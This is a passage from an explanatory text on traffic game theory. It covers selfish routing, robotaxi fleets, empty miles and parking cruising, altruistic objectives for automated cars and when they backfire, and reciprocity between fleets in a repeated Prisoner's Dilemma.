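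The assumption that delay rises in a straight line with traffic matters most. On real roads, a few extra cars make little difference until the road is nearly full, and then delays climb steeply. Suppose the narrow road takes x⁴ hours instead of x. Selfish drivers all still use it and take an hour. The best plan now sends only a third of them by the wide road, which cuts the narrow road to 12 minutes and the average to about 28. The price of anarchy is then about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. For such roads, Roughgarden and Tardos proved only a looser guarantee, that the total travel time of selfish traffic never exceeds that of twice as many cars routed in the best way.

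In mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, selfish routing can be any number of times slower than the best routing, even when delay rises in a straight line with traffic. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) shows this with a version of Pigou's roads, under the generous assumption that automated cars add no delay, as if they could follow one another with no gaps. Suppose one car in ten has a human driver, the wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes an hour when all the human drivers use it. Selfish choice again puts everybody on the narrow road for an hour. If the human drivers took the wide road, the automated cars would take no time on the narrow one, and the average would fall to 6 minutes. Selfish choice therefore makes the average trip ten times as long, and the ratio grows as the share of human drivers shrinks.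 Cities are unlikely to adopt the efficient solution in this example, which is to send every human driver by the slower road.

Adding a road can also slow traffic, which is known as Braess's paradox. In one example, two routes cross a town, and each has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all cars using it. Traffic divides evenly between the routes, and every trip takes 90 minutes. The city then opens a link between the midpoints that takes no time to drive, so a car can use both x-hour stretches and avoid both one-hour stretches. No driver can get a faster trip by choosing another route, so they all go this way, and every trip takes two hours.

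### Why a fleet counts some of the delay it causes

A car that joins a busy road slows everyone else. With 10,000 cars on Pigou's narrow road, one more car takes an hour to get through and delays each of the others by about a third of a second, which adds up to another hour. A private owner loses only the first hour. A company that owns 4,000 of the 10,000 cars also loses 24 minutes of the second, because 40% of that delay falls on its own cars.

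This changes what a selfish company does. If a fleet has 40% of the traffic and private cars make up the rest, the fleet's average time is shortest when it sends half its cars by the wide road. The narrow road then takes 48 minutes. The fleet's cars average 54 minutes, 6 less than before, and all traffic averages about 50. If fleets of equal size carried all the traffic, the average would be 45 minutes with one fleet, just under 47 with two, just under 49 with three and 55 with ten. On these roads, a city with two or three big robotaxi companies would get most of the benefit of central control even if each company served only itself.

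In the mixed example, however, the private cars take 48 minutes and the fleet's cars take 54. A company may soon lose passengers if they arrive later than people who drive themselves.

In a simulation, a small selfish fleet gained at human drivers' expense. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, let 1,000 simulated drivers learn over 200 days which of two routes to take, then replaced some of them with connected automated vehicles under one operator. People in this model judge travel times imperfectly, so they leave one route a little faster than the other. A small fleet that minimised its own total time sent every car down the faster route, which slowed the people already there. A large fleet spread its cars across both routes because they would otherwise have slowed one another. Both groups then travelled faster than before the fleet was introduced, and the human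 drivers gained more, although travel times became less equal across drivers.

A company may also care more about winning customers than about saving time. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, model a city where drivers can either hand their car over to a fleet's routing service or choose their own route, and can switch each day. The fleet can often hold the whole market by copying the routes drivers would have chosen themselves. But when some drivers like automated driving more than others, its best strategy is to choose routes unpredictably.

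A fleet can make traffic worse than it needs to be and still keep all its customers, as an example with invented figures shows. Each morning the fleet crowds one of two equal roads at random, so that road takes 40 minutes and the other takes 20. Independent drivers can't tell which road is crowded, so they average 30 minutes. The fleet always sends its most reluctant customers down the 20-minute road and its enthusiasts down the crowded one. If the enthusiasts mind a minute of hands-free travel only 70% as much as a minute at the wheel, their 40 minutes feels like 28. Both groups prefer this to driving themselves for an average of 30 minutes, so nobody wants to leave the fleet. No operator is known to do this, and the model has only one fleet, one origin and one destination. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) sets up a similar contest between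 several fleets, in which drivers also consider whether a fleet's past offers were credible.

Size therefore helps only if the company is trying to reduce its vehicles' delay. Engineers could instead build cars that minimise everybody's travel time, as *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) assumes, but somebody would have to give companies a reason to want them.

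### Cruising instead of parking

An automated car doesn't have to wait near its owner. It can look for a free space further out, go home, or drive around until its owner needs it. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, argues that many privately owned cars would drive around as slowly as they could. A slow car uses more energy per kilometre but much less per hour, so a car that is only waiting for its owner saves money by sitting in a traffic jam.

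Cars can slow one another down this way without agreeing to. In Millard-Ball's simulation of downtown San Francisco, each car turned onto the slowest street at every junction, unless that street was nearly gridlocked. The cars soon gathered on the same few streets. With 4,000 cars, less than 15% of the number that park downtown at the busiest time, their speed fell below 2 kilometres an hour. Cars that turned at random went about 5 kilometres an hour faster.

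Cruising in an electric car at 2 kilometres an hour costs about $0.48 an hour, while drivers who pay for parking downtown pay an average of $2.94. Millard-Ball took 86,453 car trips from the city's transport model for a weekday in 2015 and assigned each trip the cheapest option.

| What the car does | Share of trips | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Parks free, as it does now | 39.4% | $0.00 |
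| Drives to a free street space | 12.7% | $0.22 |
| Goes home | 7.9% | $0.20 |
| Cruises | 39.9% | $0.48 |

The average cost of parking falls from $4.66 a trip to $0.48. Millard-Ball predicted that cheaper parking would lead to 98% more trips, based on a typical estimate of how strongly people respond to parking prices. Driving between passengers adds another 8%, so vehicle travel to, from and within downtown goes up by 106%. Other assumptions about prices and responses give increases between 62% and 152%.

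The estimate that trips would double is less certain than the estimate of cruising. It extrapolates from research on how people respond to parking prices to a 90% price cut, and applies that response to all trips, including the 39% that already park free and would see no change in price. If only the trips that now pay for parking grew by 98%, the total would rise by about 59%. The simulation, however, underestimates how much traffic would slow, because it leaves out the buses, pedestrians and ordinary traffic that would make real streets jam sooner. Millard-Ball presents the results as an illustration of scale and leaves out how garages, employers and the city would react.

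Brad Templeton (2019) replied in a blog post, *No, cars won't circle around in traffic to avoid paying for parking*, that the scenario is unlikely. Templeton argues that driving that slowly is illegal and would probably cost more than 50 cents an hour, while parking may cost less than that for cars that can go anywhere and squeeze in tightly. Templeton adds that a city would have to police only a dozen companies, which need permission to operate, instead of a million drivers.

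The point about enforcement is the strongest, because a carmaker that sold a "waste time" setting would risk a ban. But the cars in the simulation are slow mainly because they are stuck behind one another, which would be hard to prosecute. Raising the cost of cruising doesn't solve the problem either. When Millard-Ball raised it to $1.98 an hour, only 6% of trips cruised, but most of the others switched to free street spaces, and vehicle travel still rose by 112%. Cheap parking for robots would bring in extra trips in the same way. Millard-Ball proposes charging cars for time spent on the street, whether they are moving or parked.

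Each cruising car cuts its costs by joining the others, so the cars coordinate very well among themselves. This is awkward for anyone who wants machines to cooperate, because the coordination harms the bus passengers behind them, much as two fleets harmed the third fleet's passengers by holding the station bays between them.

### Robotaxis with nobody in them

Robotaxis have less reason to seek out traffic jams, since a car stuck in one can't reach its next customer, but they still drive many miles empty. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up the monthly figures that Waymo must file with California's public utilities regulator. Between August 2023 and December 2025, Waymo's cars drove 86.3 million miles in the state on 13.8 million trips. They carried passengers for about 54% of those miles and drove the remaining 40 million or so empty.

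The share of miles driven with a passenger began at 36% and climbed as the service grew, but it has stayed between 55% and 57% since the middle of 2025. Uber and Lyft are little better. Earlier research found that their cars drove over 40% of all miles without a passenger, although those cars still had a human driver who would eventually want to go home.

When Streetsblog NYC (2026) covered a critical report on robotaxi traffic from Open Plans, a campaign group that shares a parent company with the site, Waymo replied that its empty travel in California was decreasing over time. This is true per trip but not in total. Empty driving fell 45%, from about 5.1 miles a trip in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025, but the number of trips grew by an average of 15% a month, so total empty miles rose enormously.

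Abdelhalim also separates the drive to a waiting passenger from the miles a car covers before anyone has booked it. Pick-up drives have slowly shrunk as a share of the total, probably because a bigger fleet has a car closer to each customer. The miles before a booking show no trend. The transport writer David Zipper called this unassigned driving "the biggest problem" in an interview with Streetsblog San Francisco (2026), which reported that the cars seem to drive around more or less aimlessly. This can't be confirmed from the filings, which record a car heading for a neighbourhood where people will soon want rides the same way as a car circling because it has nowhere to stop. The public versions are also heavily redacted.

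### What rival fleets lose by not pooling their passengers

Some empty driving is unavoidable, because trips often end away from where the next passengers are. Splitting the passengers between companies can add more. *The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services* (Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee, 2017) compares one company serving a whole city with two companies that each serve part of it, and counts the extra empty driving needed to return cars to where passengers are.

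If 100 people an hour ride from the centre to the airport and 100 ride back, a single company can serve them all without empty trips. If each rider instead picks one of two companies by tossing a coin, company A might get 53 riders going out and 47 coming back, which leaves B with 47 and 53. A then sends 6 empty cars back to the centre, while B sends 6 empty cars to the airport. On average, the two companies together make about 11 empty trips an hour for 200 rides. With a hundred times as many riders, chance differences grow only tenfold, so there are about 113 empty trips for 20,000 rides, which is a smaller share of the total.

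If demand is lopsided, say 150 riders out and 50 back, splitting the riders between two companies by coin toss adds almost no empty trips. A single company would have to send 100 cars back empty, and two companies would send about 50 each. Séjourné and colleagues prove that the same two patterns hold in general, and they found both in New York taxi records from May and June 2016, sometimes in consecutive hours of one day.

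Companies that are popular in different places do much worse. Suppose 100 people an hour ride each way between a city and its airport, one to a car. If company A carries 70% of the riders to the airport but only 30% of those coming back, and company B carries the rest, each company has to send 40 empty cars an hour in one direction. The number of empty cars grows in proportion to demand. In the New York simulations, uneven market shares made the extra cost 10 to 100 times larger as demand grew. Séjourné and colleagues take the split of passengers as given, so their model leaves out any effect of competition on prices and service.

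Competing companies also need more vehicles in total. Kondor, Bojic and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility*, used taxi trips from five cities to work out how many cars a company needs to reach 95% of its customers within five minutes. They found that a company needs some cars in proportion to its trips, plus a fixed reserve of idle cars spread across the city so that one is always near the next caller. Each additional company needs its own reserve.

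This matters more when the reserve is a larger share of the whole fleet. Each additional company increases the total number of cars by 2.5% in Manhattan, 8.5% in Singapore and 67% in Curitiba, Brazil, where trips are much sparser. Most cities with robotaxis are less dense than Manhattan, so its figure is probably too low for them. But the simulated companies handled requests in the order they came and used a simple method to move idle cars, so better software might shrink the reserve.

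Running separate fleets is least efficient for the smallest company. With three companies in Singapore holding 50%, 35% and 15% of the market, the largest needs 8.5% more cars than its share of a single combined fleet, and the smallest needs 48% more. Kondor and colleagues point out that passengers can choose between several companies without this waste if the companies all draw on one shared pool of requests. Séjourné and colleagues similarly suggest that a good number of driverless cars should take bookings from more than one platform. Passengers in Austin already book Waymo's cars through Uber's app, but a Tesla there can't pick up a Waymo customer.

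A shared pool helps the small companies most. In the Singapore example, the market leader would cut its own fleet by less than a tenth but lose a large cost advantage over its rivals. It might well refuse to join, even though the three companies together would need about 14% fewer cars.

Robotaxis also compete with buses and trains. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) models a robotaxi company and a public transport operator that share a city. When both abandon the jointly best plan to serve their own interests, the cost to society rises by 6 to 7% in light traffic and by 34% in heavy traffic. These figures are for a single selfish response by each side, and the two might eventually settle on different plans. Still, the figures are consistent with Pigou's roads, where selfish choices do the most damage when the road is full.

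### What sharing information achieves

If companies won't pool their passengers, their cars could at least share information. Loke's review of cooperative vehicles collects experiments on this, nearly all of them simulations, and the results are mixed.

In the most encouraging study, cars that met at junctions compared plans over short-range radio and spread themselves across different roads. They arrived up to 30% sooner than cars that all took the shortest route by distance, whatever the traffic. They coordinated in small local groups, with no central controller or citywide agreement, which is promising for fleets that have little else in common. But drivers with a navigation app already avoid some jams, so the gain over ordinary selfish driving is probably smaller.

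Loke reports a cut of up to 25% in the time cars needed to find a parking space. The cars received a list of free spaces at the entrance to a car park, told one another which space they were heading for, and negotiated when two were heading for the same one. In another study, cars shared information about free spaces but did not negotiate, and search times barely fell and sometimes rose.

For example, ten cars might be looking for parking when they all hear that a space has come free. The car that gets the space saves 5 minutes, and each car that arrives too late wastes 3. If all ten go, one saves 5 minutes and the other nine lose 27 in total. More careful software would allow for the competition and send each car only some of the time. But as long as going saves time on average, more cars will go, until it no longer does. With these figures, this happens when each car goes about a quarter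 of the time, and the cars then gain nothing on average from hearing about the space. If only one car had received the message, or the ten had agreed which of them should go, they would have saved 5 minutes in total.

Pigou's drivers are in the same position. They all end up on the narrow road because they know exactly how long both roads take. Knowing whose turn it was to take the wide road would help them, but better traffic data would not.

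Loke mentions that cars could reduce the competition without negotiating if each told others only about the parking spaces it doesn't want. The sender loses almost nothing, so even a selfish company might allow it. But the company could also send the message only to its own cars, and it has a strong reason to do so when spaces are scarce.

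## Giving weight to others in a machine's objective

If a company's software counts only its own customers' time, the company will probably keep information about parking spaces to its own cars whenever it gains from doing so. Engineers can change that by giving other road users' outcomes some weight in the objective the software maximises. For simple cases, they can work out how much weight is enough and who ends up worse off as a result.

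### An angle between self and others

Social value orientation is a psychologists' measure of how much weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own. Robotics researchers usually express it as an angle θ in this formula:

utility = cos(θ) × own outcome + sin(θ) × other's outcome

At 0 degrees a car gives weight only to its own outcome, at 45 degrees it weights both outcomes equally, and at 90 degrees it gives weight only to the other's. Psychologists call these orientations egoistic, prosocial and altruistic. Below zero, the car treats the other's losses as gains. At −45 degrees, which psychologists call competitive, the car would delay itself by 2 seconds to delay the other by 3.

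Suppose a car on a freeway can slow down to let another car merge. Yielding delays it by 2 seconds and saves the merging car 5, so it yields if 5 sin(θ) is larger than 2 cos(θ). This is true when tan(θ) exceeds 2/5, or when θ is above about 22 degrees. A prosocial car therefore yields, but it would not if the merging car stood to save only 1 second. Companies are unlikely to sell a car at 90 degrees, because it would yield to save the other car a second even if this delayed its own passenger by ten minutes.

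A modest angle is enough to remove the social dilemma at the crowded junction described earlier. A car that waits there loses 10 seconds and saves the other 30, whatever the other does, so both cars wait if their angles are above about 18 degrees. The two cars stuck nose to nose on the narrow street each already prefer that exactly one of them reverse, but no angle between 0 and 90 degrees determines which one.

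The formula also becomes ambiguous when there is more than one "other". Suppose a third car follows the yielding car and also loses 2 seconds. If the software adds up the others' outcomes, they gain 3 seconds, and the car yields above 34 degrees. If it averages them, the gain is 1.5 seconds, and the car yields only above 53 degrees. Two companies could therefore both set their cars to 45 degrees, and only one company's cars would let the merging car in. With four cars following, the others lose 3 seconds in total, so no car with an angle between 0 and 90 degrees would yield under either convention.

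### Estimating other drivers' angles

An autonomous car could better predict which drivers would let it in if it could estimate how much weight they give to others. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) developed a way to estimate this weight, expressed as an angle, from how drivers move. They first used recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 to infer what drivers value when they consider only themselves. For each candidate angle, their software then calculates the path a driver with that angle would take, assuming that all drivers respond as well as they can to one another. It assigns a higher probability to angles whose calculated paths are closer to the driver's real one. The software keeps updating the estimate and uses it to predict the driver's next moves.

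The researchers tested the method on 92 merges from the same recordings. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with that baseline, the mean squared error in predicted positions was 5% lower when the model treated drivers as egoists who react to one another, 18% lower with the best fixed angle for each encounter, and 25% lower with an angle that the software kept re-estimating. A 25% cut in squared error corresponds to a cut of only about 13% in the typical distance between the predicted and real positions.

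The angle probably doesn't measure a lasting trait. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic at first, when leaving no gap, more prosocial a few seconds later, when dropping back, and egoistic again after the other car had merged. A driver's concern for others probably doesn't change twice in a few seconds, so the estimate may do little more than summarize what the driver is doing at the time.

The estimate also depends on what the driver gives up by yielding. In the merging example, a driver who gives up 2 seconds must have an angle of at least 22 degrees. If the driver was about to brake anyway and gives up only 1 second, 11 degrees is enough. A driver who yields for fear of a crash may not care about the other car at all.

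A car can benefit from estimates of other drivers' social value orientation without being cooperative itself. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane, and they suggest that an automated car could also become more competitive while merging. A robotaxi that gives no weight to others could use the same software to identify the most considerate drivers and cut in front of them. Researchers still build on the idea. *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle* (Rong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses social value orientation for both prediction and planning.

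### Training cars on altruistic rewards

Engineers can use the formula as a reward and let a car learn what to do, instead of programming it to yield in particular situations. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues did this in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. The simulated cars start with no driving skill. They share sensor data by radio but cannot share their plans, so any teamwork has to come from the reward.

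Training several cars at once is difficult because each car's surroundings include the others, whose behaviour changes as they learn. The researchers trained the cars partly in sequence and passed on what those cars had learned to the others. In a simulated highway merge, altruistic cars achieved more successful merges than egoistic ones, and traffic was safer and flowed better. The best angle was between complete selfishness and complete selflessness.

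The comparison favours altruism, however, because the researchers designed the scenario so that a car could merge safely only if all the automated cars on the highway cooperated. The human drivers were also simulated. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), which describes a similar way of training cars, acknowledges that it used neither real drivers nor realistic driving data, only a simple driving model from the literature.

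A car trained on this kind of reward may also delay some people to help others. In one of Toghi and colleagues' examples of altruism, two automated cars get into formation to slow down a human driver so that another human driver can change lanes and reach an exit. The reward goes up if the exiting driver gains more than the slowed driver loses, even though the slowed driver never agreed to help.

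*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five strategies for courteous driving. In moderate and heavy traffic, its "altruism" strategy was safer than its "egoism" strategy at the same level of courtesy, but traffic moved more slowly and the results were less fair. Both strategies worked better when all cars were equally courteous than when some were very courteous and others were not, even with the same average courtesy. Courteous cars could also benefit from their own courtesy, particularly in heavy traffic.

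### Who takes the slow road

Route choice shows more clearly who gives up time for others. In Pigou's example, a wide road always takes an hour, and a narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers all take the narrow road and average an hour, although an average of 45 minutes is possible.

Routing researchers call a car altruistic if it minimises everyone's total travel time, including its own. This corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees in the formula above, not 90. On the narrow road, such a car counts its own x hours plus the delay it causes others, which also totals x hours. It therefore takes the wide road when 2x is more than 1, which means more than half of the traffic is on the narrow road.

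Suppose a fraction a of the cars, at most half, is altruistic. The altruistic cars all take the wide road, the selfish ones all take the narrow road, and the average trip takes (1 − a)² + a hours. This is 0.84 hours when 20% of the cars are altruistic, and it reaches the optimum of 0.75 hours when 50% are.

| Altruistic share | Altruists' trip | Selfish drivers' trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
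| 0% | – | 60 min | 60 min |
| 20% | 60 min | 48 min | 50.4 min |
| 40% | 60 min | 36 min | 45.6 min |
| 50% | 60 min | 30 min | 45 min |

The first altruistic cars reduce the average travel time the most. If only a fifth of the cars are fully altruistic, the average falls to 0.84 hours, achieving nearly two thirds of the possible improvement. The average is the same if every car gives a small weight to others, with an angle of 14 degrees, because a fifth of the cars then take the wide road. The best result requires either half the cars to be fully altruistic or all of them to have an angle of 45 degrees.

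Altruism is also reliable on this kind of network, where each driver chooses one of several roads. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that if delays are linear and a share α of drivers is altruistic, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α). This limit falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the drivers are altruistic and to 1 when all are.

Only the selfish benefit, though. The altruists in the table take an hour, as they did when everyone was selfish. At 50%, each of them could save half an hour by switching to the narrow road.

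A fleet's passengers can lose time when its cars are altruistic. The selfish fleet described earlier, with 40% of the traffic, sent half its cars by the wide road, so its passengers averaged 54 minutes and private drivers took 48. If the company made its cars altruistic, they would all take the wide road. Its passengers would then take 60 minutes and private drivers only 36. The average trip across the city would be nearly 5 minutes shorter, but the company's customers would have to accept trips 24 minutes longer than those of private drivers.

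Some passengers might accept a sacrifice. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) ran a representative survey in Germany, using interactive pictures of traffic situations to ask people how an automated car should drive. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. But they didn't have to live with their choices, and someone who arrives later than the neighbours every morning may feel differently. The burden would be easier to justify if the altruistic cars belonged to a city or took turns with others.

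### When altruistic cars make traffic worse

On more complicated networks, altruistic cars can slow traffic down overall. This can happen when some cars cannot use every road. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give an example with three roads, which is adapted slightly here:

- A freeway always takes an hour.
- A main road takes 2x hours when a share x of all cars uses it.
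- A back road always takes 1 hour and 54 minutes.

Half the cars are automated and may not use the freeway.

If all cars are selfish, the automated cars take the main road, the human drivers take the freeway, and every trip takes an hour. Now suppose the automated cars become altruistic. Moving to the back road adds 54 minutes to an automated car's own trip but appears to save the other cars on the main road an hour in total, so all the automated cars move. But as soon as the main road speeds up, human drivers switch to it from the freeway, until it takes an hour again. The human drivers' trips still take an hour, the automated cars' trips take almost twice as long as before, and the average trip rises from 60 minutes to 87.

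The altruistic cars can make traffic worse because they do not account for other cars taking the space they leave. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculated the worst case for networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delays rise linearly with traffic, altruistic cars can raise total travel time to at most 1.5 times its all-selfish level. This worst case occurs when exactly half the cars are altruistic; with 10%, the limit is 1.1 times. If delays rise with the fourth power of traffic, as in a standard traffic engineering formula, the worst case is 3 times the all-selfish level.

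These limits are higher than the price of anarchy for the same kinds of road (4/3 and about 2.15). So in the worst case, making half the cars altruistic multiplies travel time by more than selfishness ever does. Hill and Brown cite Brown's later paper, *When Altruism Is Worse than Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2021), for the result that the harm has no upper limit when altruists can't use all the roads.

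They also prove that, on networks of the same type, additional altruists never increase total travel time if all cars can use the same routes and no physically possible route is off limits. City streets rarely meet these conditions because they often have links between parallel routes. With such links, additional altruists can increase total travel time even when every car may use every route.

The town in the earlier example of Braess's paradox shows how. Two routes cross it, each with a congested stretch and a stretch that always takes an hour, and a link in the middle lets drivers use both congested stretches. Suppose traffic has grown by half, so that a congested stretch now takes 1.5x hours when a share x of the cars uses it. A third of the drivers take each original route, the remaining third take the link, and every trip takes two hours. There is also a country road, which no selfish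 driver uses because it takes 2 hours and 54 minutes.

An altruistic car on one of the original routes delays others by an hour in total, so it moves to the country road, even though its own trip then takes 54 minutes longer. More selfish drivers then use the link, both congested stretches fill up again, and everyone not on the country road still takes two hours. If 10% of the cars are altruistic, the average trip gets longer by more than 5 minutes. It keeps getting longer until a third of the cars are altruistic, when it reaches 138 minutes. Yet if all the cars were altruistic, nobody would use the link or the country road, and the average would be 105 minutes.

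In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei look for conditions that planners could check on a particular network. They assume that the delay on every road rises with the same power of its traffic, which makes the equilibrium travel time unique, and they find three cases.

Altruistic cars never raise the total if they only replace human drivers, meaning that no route ends up with more human drivers than before. This is always true where traffic passes through junctions in a fixed order and chooses only between parallel roads from one junction to the next.

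Altruistic cars make no difference if every route would take the same time when empty. In this case, they rank the routes in the same way as selfish cars, which already divide themselves among the routes as well as possible.

Altruists raise the total travel time when the extra time they spend exceeds the time everyone else saves. Yi and Wei prove this for small numbers of altruists and linear delays, when the altruists take a route that no selfish driver uses. The effect on the total depends on how much longer that route takes and how the human drivers' travel time changes once the altruists switch to it. In the Braess town, the route takes 54 minutes longer and the human drivers' travel time does not change.

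Yi and Wei also simulated a six-road network with a similar layout. With one set of travel times, adding altruistic cars generally reduced total delay, although over wide ranges it had no effect. After they altered the direct road, total delay rose until the share of altruistic cars reached about 5%. The increase was much smaller than in the worst cases, but a city with a new robotaxi fleet would pass through this range first.

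Putting all the altruistic cars under one controller doesn't help by itself. Yi and Wei prove that if delay curves are convex, a controller that takes the human drivers' routes as given gets the same result as cars that choose separately. A controller that predicts how human drivers will react can do better. It can at least send its cars where selfish cars would have gone, so it never has to make traffic worse. An altruistic objective therefore needs a good forecast of other people's behaviour.

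### A ramp where most of the altruism is wasted

Even with such a forecast, altruistic cars may achieve nothing for a long time. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, studied weaving ramps, short stretches of highway where some cars merge while others cross lanes to exit. Cars going straight on in the lane next to the ramp can stay there despite the disruption or move to the inner lane. Moving over disturbs traffic in the inner lane and obstructs cars heading for the exit, so selfish drivers do it too often.

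In the model, a central controller directs the altruistic cars so as to minimise total delay, taking the human drivers' response into account. In the main example, total delay doesn't change until about 60% of the lane's through traffic is altruistic. It then falls to its minimum at about 70% and stays there.

The reason is that for each altruistic driver who stays in the lane, one selfish driver leaves it. Of every 100 cars going straight on, about 60 stay in the lane if all are selfish, whereas 70 would be best. If 30 of the 100 are altruistic and all stay, 30 of the selfish drivers also stay and 40 move over, so the total staying is still about 60. Once 60 altruists are staying, all 40 selfish drivers have moved over, and only additional altruists can raise the number who stay.

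On Pigou's roads the pattern is the opposite, and the first altruists do the most good. All the selfish drivers are already on the narrow road, so when an altruist leaves it, there is no selfish driver on the wide road to take its place. At the ramp, selfish drivers use both lanes and are indifferent between them, so they quickly cancel out any small change. How much good a few altruistic cars can do therefore depends heavily on whether selfish drivers can take the places they leave.

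Between 60% and 70%, the improvement comes from the altruists staying in the slower lane while all the selfish drivers use the faster one. The altruists' own delays begin to fall only after total delay has reached its minimum.

Wang and colleagues also gave the cars different social value orientations. In their formula, unlike the usual one, sin(θ) multiplies the car's effect on total delay, including its own delay, so a fully altruistic car is at 90 degrees. With a mix of orientations, total delay fell in steps separated by flat stretches. In one comparison, the improvement began when about 75% of the cars were automated, instead of about 65% with a single type of altruistic car. Partly altruistic cars did not reach the best result, however many there were.

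The percentages apply only to the ramp in the example. The researchers fitted their model to a traffic simulator. Its predictions were typically within 2% of the simulator's results under the original conditions, but up to 11% off when they changed speeds. They also warn that the model suits freely flowing traffic and may fail when queues form, which is when a city would most want help from altruistic cars.

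### Altruism with a concern for fairness

All the objectives so far add up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. On Pigou's roads, such an objective can be met even if the same people take the slow road every day. An objective that included fairness would penalize that.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two concerns in one formula:

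utility = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

α is the weight an agent gives to its own reward, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values penalise inequality more. For example, suppose two cars can either save 9 minutes and 1 minute, or 4.5 minutes each. With equal weights and ρ = 1, the unequal option scores 5 and the equal option scores 4.5. At ρ = 0.5, the unequal option scores only 4, so the equal option is better.

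The researchers tested the formula on pairs of learning agents in two computer games. In *Cleanup*, agents earn points by picking apples, but the apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Agents with the combined objective both did a substantial share of the cleaning in 9 of 10 runs. When agents were trained to maximise the pair's average reward instead, one cleaned while the other picked apples in all 10 runs, and together they collected about 40% less. In *Harvest*, where agents must avoid stripping the trees bare, the combined objective also gave the highest total.

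Agents cleaned more, up to a point, as they became more altruistic, giving more weight to the other's reward. A stronger preference for fairness hardly changed the amount of cleaning, but it led the agents to divide the work more evenly. When they gave too little weight to their own reward, their shares of both the work and the apples became very unequal.

These games differ greatly from traffic. The researchers chose α and ρ separately for each game, and both agents always had the same preferences, so neither had to deal with a selfish partner. They also mention that their agents tended not to punish free riders. On a real road, an altruistic car whose objective gave fairness a large weight would have a reason to stop taking the slow route when selfish drivers got too far ahead, which would protect its passengers but reduce the benefit to everyone else.

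### Smoothing traffic for the cars behind

Some considerate driving barely delays the passenger. In dense traffic, when one driver brakes lightly, the driver behind may brake harder, and so on until cars further back stop. This stop-and-go wave can travel back along the road even without an accident or bottleneck ahead. A car can absorb part of the wave by leaving a larger gap and driving steadily. If the cars ahead alternate between 0 and 60 kilometres an hour and average 30, a car that holds a steady 30 arrives at about the same time, and the cars behind it don't need to stop either.

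The main drawback is that other drivers may cut into the gap. Suppose five do so and each delays the car by 2 seconds, while each of 40 cars behind it saves fuel and braking worth 1 second. The car loses 10 seconds and the others gain 40 in total, so an angle of just over 14 degrees would be enough to make smoothing worthwhile. A smaller angle would be enough if the car also saved fuel itself.

Smoothing may also work when few cars are automated. Yi and Wei mention early research in which a single automated vehicle damped stop-and-go waves. Wang and colleagues mention simulations in which average speeds rose when 5 to 10% of the cars were automated and suitably programmed. Drivers stuck behind a steady car in the same lane can't easily undo its effect, unlike the selfish drivers at the weaving ramp.

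The largest road test took place in November 2022, when the CIRCLES consortium of universities, carmakers and public agencies sent 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Members of the team later estimated the fuel use of surrounding drivers from roadside camera recordings and a model of fuel use. Drivers appeared to use less fuel the closer they were behind a controlled car. This is encouraging, but comparing similar mornings with and without the controlled cars would give stronger evidence, because drivers who end up close behind one may differ from the rest in other ways.

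All 100 cars were part of one project. Rival fleets would each have a reason to leave the smoothing to the others, since the cars behind a smoothing car benefit no matter which company owns it.

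## Reciprocity and learned cooperation among self-interested machines

A company that gives no weight to other people's time may still let a rival's cars go first if it expects the favour back. This kind of cooperation requires the same parties to meet repeatedly.

### How likely the next meeting has to be

Game theorists often use the payoffs below, where higher numbers are better. For two fleets at the crowded junction described earlier, cooperating means waiting behind the line and defecting means entering.

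| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the original junction example, both fleets defect if they meet only once, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma.

Now suppose that after every meeting there is a probability w of another. Each fleet cooperates until the other defects, and from then on it defects forever. A fleet that keeps cooperating gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A fleet that defects straight away gets 5 once and 1 at every later meeting, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means

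w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

Defecting gains a fleet 2 points now but loses it 2 points at every later meeting, so it is worthwhile only if the expected number of later meetings is less than one. With the delays in the original junction example, a car gains 10 seconds by entering and loses 20 at each later meeting, so a 1/3 probability of another meeting after each one is enough to sustain cooperation.

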